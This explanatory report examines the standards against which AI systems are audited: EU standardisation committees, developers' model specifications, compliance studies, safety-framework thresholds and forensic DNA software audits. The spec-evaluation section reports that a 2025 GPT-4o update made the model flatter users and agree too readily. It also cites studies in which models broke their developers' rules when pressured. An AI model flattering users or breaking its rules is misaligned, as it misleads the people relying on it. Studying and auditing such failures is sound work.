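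Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning people with an interest, but not to publishing a list of who they work for, which would exclude nobody. About such a list, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess its effect on the standards bodies' business model.

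Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In April 2026 she wrote again, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, to ask for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. She pointed out that the court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

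The European Ombudsman's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records her decision of 25 November 2026 that there was no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, the standards undergo a meaningful review before approval, and the Commission is working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

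Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so she has not ruled on whether the committee's membership is balanced. A jobseeker can claim a right under the 2024 ruling to read a harmonised standard once the Commission has cited it, but has no established right to learn which companies' employees argued for a particular clause.

### Political questions that nobody answers

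Galvagna's paper raises a problem that a better-balanced committee might not solve. EU product law relies on legislators to make the political choices and on standards bodies to work out the technical means. This works for boats, because the law itself sets the maximum noise in decibels. For AI, legislators called for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" level of risk. Galvagna argued in March 2023, while they were still negotiating the AI Act, that such words leave the political choice to the standards committee, which will not make it either.

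The interviews support this prediction. Ansgar Koene, who led one of JTC 21's working groups, said that the experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define them. Filip explained that a technical committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by a machine, but it cannot decide how much privacy workers should give up to avoid an injury.

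James Davenport, a mathematician who represented Britain's standards body on the committee, used hiring software as his example. He knew of no British or EU law that specifies whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or reflect the proportions among the applicants. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for 100 places on a shortlist. With equal numbers, 50 of each get through, or about 6 percent of the men and 25 percent of the women. With proportional numbers, 80 men and 20 women do, or 10 percent of each. A programmer has to choose a rule, and Davenport thought it unreasonable to expect engineers to settle what politicians had left open.

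Representatives of the public did not want the committee to settle it either. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), said that "nobody wants standards to replace law and policy". National unions disagree with one another, and a uniform rule could leave some workers worse off.

If legislators and the committee both decline to choose, the provider chooses. Galvagna calls this a regulatory gap. Her evidence was thin, since most of the experts she approached declined to talk and the interviews took place in spring 2022, before the Commission had formally requested any standards. But the later drafts largely support her, because they leave the acceptable level of risk and the tolerance for bias to the provider. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged in Corporate Europe Observatory's report that focusing on process makes outcomes harder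 to enforce. Kroet reports that he added that a product can carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, and still be biased.

Davenport went too far in concluding that civil-society organisations could not help the committee interpret such terms. Leaving the tolerance to providers is itself a decision that benefits some people and harms others, and members representing jobseekers might have demanded that providers at least publish the figure.

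Galvagna proposes two ways for public authorities to answer the questions themselves. The Commission could write *common specifications*, official rules with the same legal effect as harmonised standards, and consult more widely than the standards bodies do. Alternatively, a public benchmarking institute could set thresholds for particular uses. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

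### Asking a jury

A public authority that wanted to set a threshold for hiring tools would still need to find out what people consider fair. One option is a *citizens' jury*, or community jury. The organisers recruit a small group, often chosen to resemble the wider population, and pay its members for their time. Experts explain the problem and answer questions over several days, and the jurors then deliberate and vote. Microsoft's Community Jury, one of the few participatory tools available to auditors, adapts this method for product teams.

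A British trial shows that a jury can judge how much accuracy and explanations matter in different uses of AI. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, ran two five-day juries of 18 people each. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions, and chose one for each of four uses: two medical, one in recruitment and one in criminal justice. They preferred accuracy to explanations for the medical uses, but for recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation helps people notice bias and improve their chances next time.

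So lay people can work through a technical trade-off and give reasons, and their answer depends on the use. This is a problem for a horizontal standard, which applies the same clauses to medical devices and hiring tools. But the trial involved only 36 people in one country, and no company or regulator had to adopt the result. The jurors also chose among systems that the organisers had described. Whoever writes the question keeps a good deal of power over the result. For example, if a vendor convenes a jury to choose between tolerances of 8 and 10 points, the jury cannot choose 5.

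### Paying for seats

The EU's main method is to pay organisations to represent the public in the committees. Its regulation on standardisation provides for four such bodies, which speak for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. For work on all kinds of standards, including those for AI, the Commission pays these annual averages:

| Organisation | Interest | Annual funding |
|---|---|---|
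| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The largest sum goes to the organisation for small firms, which can sell AI as well as buy it. Groups that specialise in, say, disability or privacy have no funded seat of their own under this scheme, although some rights organisations take part in JTC 21 by other routes. A candidate for a funded seat needs a mandate from organisations in at least two thirds of the member states, so none of the organisations at a workshop Galvagna held could have qualified.

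The funded organisations have some say over the agenda. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafted the standards on risk and quality management. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly observes. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, which ran the membership survey. According to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), the Commission regards the task group as a test case for involving civil society.

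Even participants with funding are short of time. Saint-Aubin estimated that each standard takes two to ten hours a month, for up to five years in a new field such as AI. Following the seven main standards for the AI Act would therefore take 14 to 70 hours a month. People who miss meetings lose influence, and those who join halfway through often can't follow the discussion.

### When participation is only for show

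A seat can also lend a standard legitimacy without changing its content. After commenting on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that ANEC had contributed to one standard for six years and got one line changed. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this danger "participation-washing". They also warn that a company can exploit a community by benefiting from its knowledge and labour while giving little or nothing back. For example, a vendor might ask disabled jobseekers to spend three unpaid evenings finding faults in its software, then sell the improved version and mention the consultation in its brochure.

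The practitioners whom Galvagna interviewed took the problem seriously but did not conclude that participation is useless. Filip argued that the amount of surviving text is a bad measure of influence, because committees edit so heavily that even engineers from industry are lucky to see one to three lines of their own in the final version. He had seen Saint-Aubin influence a working group by drawing attention to decent work at an earlier stage, when the group was deciding which standards to write.

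Koene described a clearer effect in a group on algorithmic bias that he chaired at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association that also publishes standards. Members without a background in computer science suggested annexes on cultural differences and on how different countries' laws treat bias. Members with a background in social science led the work of identifying whom a biased system might harm, and found groups that the law does not expressly protect. For a hiring tool, such a group might be people returning to work after caring for a relative. This contribution matters even if it takes up only a line, because an auditor never tests for harm to a group that nobody has listed.

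Another British representative, Adam Leon Smith, thought participation was useful when participants knew the subject. He would want an expert on homelessness, but not necessarily one on voting rights, to help with a standard for banking.

Several interviewees wanted more funding and training, and some relied on a central office that follows the drafts and asks outside groups for comments when it needs them. This lets an overworked trade unionist contribute for an afternoon instead of five years. But when Giovannini once asked a coalition of 15 groups specialising in AI policy how they would reword vague requirements in the AI Act, none of them answered. She argues that legislators should either pay for proper representation or stop using standards to make public policy.

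These accounts come from people who stayed in the process, so they probably make it look better than it would to those who gave up. If a committee published each proposal from a civil-society group with its reason for accepting or rejecting it, outsiders could tell whether the committee had considered a rejected proposal or ignored it. The confidentiality rules at CEN and CENELEC currently prevent this.

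### An independent standards board

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, want to take standard-setting away from industry altogether. They argue that audits by a company's own staff easily become "safety-washing", that outside audits need credible standards, and that standards led by industry lack credibility. They also argue that government regulation does not solve the problem, because rules tend to stay fixed while the technology changes. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising its standards, adapt them to different kinds of models and uses, and consult the people affected throughout. Their precedents include aviation, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals and financial accounting.

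American accounting offers an example of how such a board can gain independence. Until 2002, the accountants' professional association wrote the standards for auditing listed companies. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The law allowed only two of the board's five members to be accountants and required all five to work full-time and give up other business, which removed much of the conflict of interest that the Commission considers unavoidable in JTC 21. The law also funded the board through fees from listed companies, so that it would not depend on voluntary contributions. The board's inspectors check whether audit firms follow the rules.

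A similar board for AI could hire engineers for their technical knowledge instead of waiting for volunteers. It could lower the tolerance for hiring tools when better tests become available, whereas JTC 21 needs years to produce a new standard. But it would need a law to give it authority, and companies would lobby over its appointments. It would also need a steady supply of experts willing to leave well-paid jobs in the industry they would regulate.

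The proposal also leaves a gap, because a board for audit standards would mainly write audit-method standards, not system standards. It could require auditors to report the impact ratio with its margin of error and to refuse any payment that depends on the verdict. But unless legislators also empowered it to set limits for systems, the hiring vendor would still choose its own tolerance, and even an independent auditor would only check whether the vendor had kept to it.

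## Against what are general-purpose AI models audited?

The hiring vendor knows what its tool is for, so it can define a qualified applicant and count how many the tool overlooks. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no single task by which to define success. The same model might rewrite a CV, fix a computer program and advise someone with chest pain. Neither an impact ratio nor a test of medical accuracy can measure whether the program runs or the CV is well written.

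A single standard for all uses would have to be about as general as "be helpful and avoid harm". Separate criteria for every use would be easier to test, but the list would never be complete, because people keep finding new uses. An auditor can avoid the problem by examining one product at a time. If a vendor builds a hiring tool on Claude, for instance, the harmonised standards for high-risk systems will apply to the tool. But the underlying model still needs its own standard, because a fault in it can affect thousands of products.

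Regulators have written few rules that apply to conversations with an AI model. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) collected 1,003 obligations from eleven documents. A panel of three language models then judged whether an AI assistant could comply with or break each obligation in a single response or action. By majority vote, 68 percent of the obligations in OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications for their own models met this test, compared with 32 percent of those in laws on AI transparency and 25 percent of those in conduct rules for financial firms.

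The difference arises mainly because laws place duties on companies. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are talking to an AI. An auditor can see from a chat whether the person was told this, but the provider's legal duty concerns the system's design.

Developers, by contrast, need detailed descriptions of good replies to train their models. These documents therefore already exist when auditors look for a standard, and auditors have started to use them.

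### Rules for behaviour and thresholds for risk

A *behaviour specification* describes how a model should respond to the people who use it. The two best-known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A *safety framework* describes which dangerous capabilities a company watches for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do if a model acquires them. An auditor can check individual replies against a behaviour specification, but needs to examine the company's tests and decisions to check whether it followed a safety framework.

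Some rules in a specification are easy to test but have no pass mark. According to OpenAI's Model Spec, code meant for use "should typically be executable with no syntax errors". An auditor can ask the model for 500 programs and count how many fail to run. But "typically" allows some failures, and OpenAI doesn't specify how many. If 20 of the 500 programs fail, the auditor can't tell from the Model Spec whether the model meets the rule.

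Some rules call for more judgement than others. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the Model Spec that says refusals should typically be "kept to a sentence" and "never be preachy". Auditors can check a reply's length by counting sentences, but they may disagree about whether it is preachy.

Safety frameworks have the same mixture. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". A Risk Report is Anthropic's public assessment of the catastrophic dangers its models pose. An auditor can check the publication dates.

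The same policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not make certain catastrophes significantly more likely. The policy doesn't define how strong the argument must be, and Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do. An auditor could therefore criticise a weak argument but would struggle to fail the company for it.

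Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review about once a year that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that every report appeared on time without deciding whether the models were safe enough to release.

### Do models follow their developers' rules?

Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that, at a minimum, a company's model should follow the company's own rules when the company's own model is the judge. If GPT-4.1 judges that GPT-4.1 has broken OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI can't easily blame the result on a judge biased against it.

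The team split three documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts for each. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and collected replies from 16 models from six developers. A judge model then used the statement and examples of good and bad replies to decide whether each reply complied.

| Developer | Statements | Prompts | Replies that complied, with the developer's own model as judge |
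|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

OpenAI's model therefore broke its developer's rules in about 220 of 920 cases. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately included prompts likely to cause trouble, so this isn't the rate in everyday use. Google's result needs even more caution, because they tested Gemini models against a 2022 set of rules written for a different system, the research chatbot Sparrow.

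With only 20 prompts per rule, the results for single rules are much less precise than the totals. If a model complies on 16 of the 20, the 95 percent margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

Rhodes and Singer tried harder to make models fail. For each rule, they wrote a direct request, one inside a longer scenario, a borderline case and one that pressures the model to break the rule. GPT-4o, released in 2024, failed 70.7 percent of the Model Spec's hard constraints. Two Claude models failed 0 and 9.1 percent of the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution.

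These figures compare different models on different documents, so OpenAI's poor results may not mean its models are worse at following rules. The nine percent figure may rest on few rules, since one failure in eleven would produce it. After adjusting for how hard each document is to follow, Rhodes and Singer could not show that models obey their own developer's rules better than other models do. They also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Models usually obey such rules, so leaving them out inflates the failure rates.

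The main judge in that study was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. To check for favouritism, Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies score the same replies. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an audit set the threshold at 0.75, a model could fail with a score of 0.65 under one judge and pass with 0.87 under another. A criterion that sets a minimum score therefore has to specify the judge as well.

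Deployed models sometimes break clear rules. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The Model Spec had an adequate rule against this, so the fault lay in the model. OpenAI attributed the behavior to how it had weighted feedback in training.

### When the rules conflict or leave the case open

A failed test can also reveal a fault in the specification. If two rules require incompatible things, the model will fail whatever it does, and more training won't help.

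*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such conflicts in the text of the Model Spec, without testing any model's behaviour. The study divided the document into 405 rules. OpenAI assigns each section one of five levels of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones, so the study compared only rules at the same level. A language model searched groups of related rules for conflicts, and for each one it had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules applied and no reply could satisfy both.

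The search produced 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one of them, a user pastes in a program that contains a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only code. The model can't follow both the rule that forbids changes the user didn't request and the rule that calls for code that runs, because the program won't run unless the model fixes the error.

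An auditor might still let the model leave the error in place and mention it in a comment, since the code only has to run "typically". OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally. The method found only five conflicts among 405 rules, but it may well have missed others.

An earlier paper, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), looked for conflicts indirectly. The researchers had language models write requests that set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests.

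The researchers then tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote, and answers they found ambiguous counted as failures. All five models failed in 0.7 percent of cases where they gave similar answers, and in 9.7 percent of cases where their answers differed most. Zhang and colleagues argue that a wide range of answers should usually include an acceptable one, so if every answer fails, the rules may be the problem.

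Looking for disagreement between models is a reasonable way to find possible conflicts, but it can't prove that a conflict exists. Xie and colleagues point out that models may disagree because their developers trained them differently. A real conflict can also go unnoticed if all the models resolve it the same way.

Even rules that don't conflict can leave a case open. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. Two other models judged the reply. OpenAI's o3 passed it because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the omission as a breach of the duty to be factual. Both readings are defensible. The two judges disagreed on about a third of 5,000 replies, with Claude flagging 48 percent as problematic and o3 flagging 36 percent.

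A clear rule can still give a bad result. Under the Model Spec that Ahmed and colleagues used, a model responding to an emergency should admit that it lacks expertise and offer only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked them down, although the person needed CPR. An auditor who reported only the score would have concluded that the models were careless about saving lives.

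If a model flatters users despite a clear rule against it, the developer has to fix the model. But if capable judges can't agree on what a rule requires, the auditor should report the disagreement to the developer and leave the case out of the pass rate.

### How one word met a threshold

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for models that automate AI research. The company worries that faster research would bring every other danger forward. The threshold can be met in two ways. One is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", has two parts:

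- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities, compared with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research.
- It must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

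The policy names no metric for overall capabilities and doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI dramatically speeds up progress but the overall rate stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed.

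METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had already reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed.

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, putting the central estimate just below 2 and calling a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,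 but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

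That week Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in her own name. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

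The same evidence could have led to a different verdict under different wording:

| Possible wording | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The company observes a doubling | Not met, in Anthropic's view |
| The company observes or expects a doubling | Met |
| An outside evaluator's best estimate is about 2 | Met |
| An outside evaluator has ruled out anything below 2 | Not met, because METR's range starts at 1.3 |
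| An outside evaluator cannot rule out a doubling | Met, because the range extends to 3 |

Including expectations makes sense for an early warning, since a company that waits for proof may have little time to prepare. But expectations are difficult to audit. Although the auditor can ask for internal forecasts and compare them with what happened, the company decides what it expects and when to announce it.

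Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed, and it described which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if it covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits important information. The policy commits the company to delaying development only in particular situations, such as when it clearly leads all its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. An earlier version included a pledge to pause with a firmer trigger, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to the news outlet Semafor.

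### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). In practice, Lena writes, the Commission enforces these duties through a code of practice that providers sign voluntarily. The Act lets providers rely on the code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard for these models exists.

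Parts of the code set definite requirements that an auditor can check. One commitment requires providers of models with systemic risk to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department. A provider that makes nobody responsible for assurance has broken the commitment.

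The provider sets and justifies its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena objects that the provider also has discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. She gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so it was unclear whether the model could have done it. OpenAI cautiously counted each refusal as a success, treating the model as capable of the task. Another provider could count refusals as failures and report that its model is less dangerous.

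The Commission is starting to develop its own methods. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the AI Office has hired a consortium to build tools that test whether models can help with cyberattacks, and to design technical methods for checking compliance. If these tools come with common pass marks, providers would for the first time face an outside criterion for a dangerous capability.

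Three US states have passed similar laws for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk, but each developer describes the thresholds and precautions it will use. Anthropic says in its policy that it addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate compliance documents, so an auditor checking compliance with the law would need those too.

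New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

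| Rules | What the law or code fixes | What the developer's own framework fixes |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The steps a provider must take and document | The acceptable level of risk, with reasons |
| California, SB 53 | Publication, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Thresholds and precautions |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publication, incident reports within 72 hours | Thresholds and precautions |
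| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Probably thresholds and precautions, since the law resembles the other two |

An independent auditor in Illinois will therefore probably spend most of the audit comparing a company's conduct with its own document. Stricter promises are easier to break, as with the hiring vendors that set their own tolerances. If one developer promises not to release any model that gives beginners significant help with biological weapons, and another promises only to "consider additional safeguards", the auditor can fail only the first for releasing such a model.

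### The case for and against developer-written standards

Developers know their models best and can update a document within weeks. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, whereas the European committee has taken years over its standards. Developers' specifications also contain far more rules that can be tested in a conversation than the laws do. Once a company has published a rule, outsiders can hold the company to it, and breaking it is embarrassing even when it is legal.

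Anthropic also argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It concludes that a company should commit to what it can achieve alone and recommend the rest to the whole industry. This is a serious argument for common rules, but a less convincing reason to trust each company's own rules, because competition also gives every company a motive to weaken its own.

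In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even then. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee anticipated criticism of the February changes and replied that the company had always been free to revise its policy. The policy had also warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. This answers the charge of bad faith, but it also means that an auditor can't treat such a commitment as fixed.

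The November announcement counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the company declared a threshold met when the threshold's wording allowed it to wait. But the announcement came after METR's two reports and while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, when a misleading statement about its risks could have had legal consequences. Outside scrutiny may therefore have influenced the decision as much as the policy did.

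A developer's own document is a fair basis for checking whether the company keeps its promises, but a poor one for deciding whether those promises are good enough. Anthropic largely agrees, and its policy recommends that third parties determine which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Martino Lena proposes a smaller step that wouldn't require regulators to set any thresholds. The AI Office would publish a list of the points at which developers make value judgements, such as how to count a refusal, and every provider would have to disclose its choice at each point.

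## Can an audit meet its standard and still fail?

Researchers have examined real audits under two American rules. Under both, an auditor could meet every requirement without finding out whether the system was good enough to use. ASB 018, a standard for testing software that analyses DNA evidence, leaves its key terms vague. New York City's Local Law 144 specifies an exact calculation for hiring tools, but it covers only some tools and some kinds of discrimination, and no result counts as a failure.

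### What the DNA software calculates

Suppose the police swab a gun that several people have handled. The swab contains a mixture of their DNA, and a forensic laboratory wants to know whether a suspect's DNA is part of it. *Probabilistic genotyping software* compares the mixture with the suspect's DNA profile and calculates a *likelihood ratio*. If the analyst thinks that three people touched the gun, the ratio is:

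P(DNA results | the suspect and two unknown people) / P(DNA results | three unknown people)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect is one of the three as if he is not. The odds that he touched the gun also depend on the other evidence, so they aren't necessarily 1,000 to 1. A ratio below 1 is evidence that he isn't one of the three. A *false positive* is a high ratio for someone whose DNA isn't in the mixture, and a *false negative* is a low ratio for someone whose DNA is.

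The analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed. For real evidence, nobody knows the true number, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably.

In March 2025, the makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, announced that 91 American laboratories were using it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, 2026). Before using such software in real cases, a laboratory has to test it on samples from known contributors. The test should establish an *operational range*, meaning the kinds of sample for which the software has performed acceptably, such as mixtures of up to four people with a certain minimum of DNA. Judges rely on this range, and in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded results because the samples lay outside it.

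ASB 018, published in 2020 by the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, governs these tests. It is an audit-method standard, so it tells laboratories how to test the software but sets no maximum error rate. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court treated compliance with this and related standards as a reason to admit the software's results.

Jin and colleagues treat the tests as audits, but the tests are less independent than most audits because the laboratory is judging software it wants to use. Two of the reports they studied also carry the copyright of ESR, which develops STRmix, and one of these opens with a memo stating that ESR submitted the summary and the data.

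### Five reports, read as leniently as possible

Jin and colleagues collected the five reports they could find in a public repository run by the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors. The reports total more than 280 pages, date from 2016 to 2024, and describe tests of STRmix by laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland.

The researchers turned every sentence in ASB 018 about what a laboratory "shall" do into a question to ask of each report. Where the wording was ambiguous, they generally chose the most permissive interpretation. For example, the standard requires "sufficient studies" of the variability in DNA testing, and the researchers asked only whether a report included tests of at least two samples that captured at least one source of variability. They then compared the audits with the aims in the standard and its factsheet, such as setting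 limits on the software's use.

All five audits could count as compliant, but none used the errors it found to limit the kinds of DNA sample the laboratory may analyze with the software.

Maryland's 2024 report gave false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". At 16 percent, the software's results wrongly suggest that about one in six people whose DNA is in the sample did not contribute to it. This could help a guilty person escape conviction, or deprive an innocent defendant of evidence that somebody else held the gun. "As expected" may be scientifically correct, since tiny or damaged samples are difficult for any method, but it means only that the results matched a prediction, and the report doesn't state what error rate would have been too high.

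The other laboratories were also reluctant to call an error a failure. New York's 2016 report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations that had produced false negatives. New York's 2021 report did set a limit by treating ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. This filters out weak results, but a false ratio of a million would still reach the jury as strong evidence.

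The amount of testing varied widely. Maryland tested 17 mixtures of five people's DNA, while New York tested 40 in 2021. Suppose one in ten such mixtures has features that make the software fail. A random set of 17 would contain none of these about one time in six, and a set of 40 about one time in seventy. Neither laboratory explained why its number of mixtures was large enough.

### How the wording let weak tests pass

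ASB 018 requires laboratories to examine four qualities. *Accuracy* means that the ratio matches one calculated by hand or by another program. *Sensitivity* is the ability to include people who contributed to a sample, *specificity* is the ability to exclude people who did not, and *precision* means that repeated runs on the same data give similar ratios. Jin and colleagues traced the weaknesses of the audits to particular words:

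| Wording in ASB 018 | What a laboratory could do and still comply |
|---|---|
| Studies shall "address" the four qualities | Report results without stating which would be acceptable |
| Studies shall "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Observe whether the ratio rises or falls, without counting errors |
| Validation checks the software against "predetermined specifications", but no clause requires anyone to write them | Look at the results first and then call them expected |
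| Studies should reveal "limitations", a term the standard does not define | Describe errors without restricting the software's use |
| Samples shall represent the cases the laboratory intends to analyse, but it need not list these | Claim that the samples were suitable |

Splitting linked matters into separate requirements caused another problem. One clause covers the four qualities and another covers the values that analysts enter. Palm Beach and Maryland measured sensitivity and specificity using the true number of contributors, which an analyst examining a real gun would not know. They could satisfy the clause on entered values with a separate experiment that varied the number of contributors and recorded how the ratio changed.

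New York's 2021 report shows why software and its users should be audited together. The laboratory's analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives occurred in such cases. The software may therefore do well in an audit that supplies the correct number but badly when analysts have to estimate it. The report also said that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct certain odd results, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do.

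A tighter clause might read: "Before testing, the laboratory shall state the highest false negative rate it accepts for each number of contributors. It shall measure the rate using its own analysts' estimates, and shall not use the software on any kind of sample for which the rate exceeds the limit." Under this invented clause, Maryland would have had to announce in advance that it accepted a 16 percent false negative rate or stop using the software on the kind of sample that produced it.

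### Limits of the study and advice to drafters

Three of the five audits predate ASB 018, and only Maryland's report claims to comply with it, so the study isn't evidence that the standard made any audit worse. But it shows that laboratories could meet the standard without changing what they already did, which is a serious criticism of a document meant to improve testing.

Jin and colleagues add that the laboratories with older audits posted no updates after 2020, although the standard advises them to review their earlier work. They see this as a sign that the laboratories thought the old audits were good enough. But posting is voluntary, so a laboratory may have done further tests without sharing them.

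An accreditation body might also read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. They chose the lenient reading to find out what the standard permits, so "could count as compliant" is not an official assessor's verdict. The researchers estimate that about 100 such reports exist, and they saw five, all for one product. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses about such software, so they know unusually well how laboratories use it, but they also have a professional stake in the dispute. The study does not establish how often the software has misled a jury.

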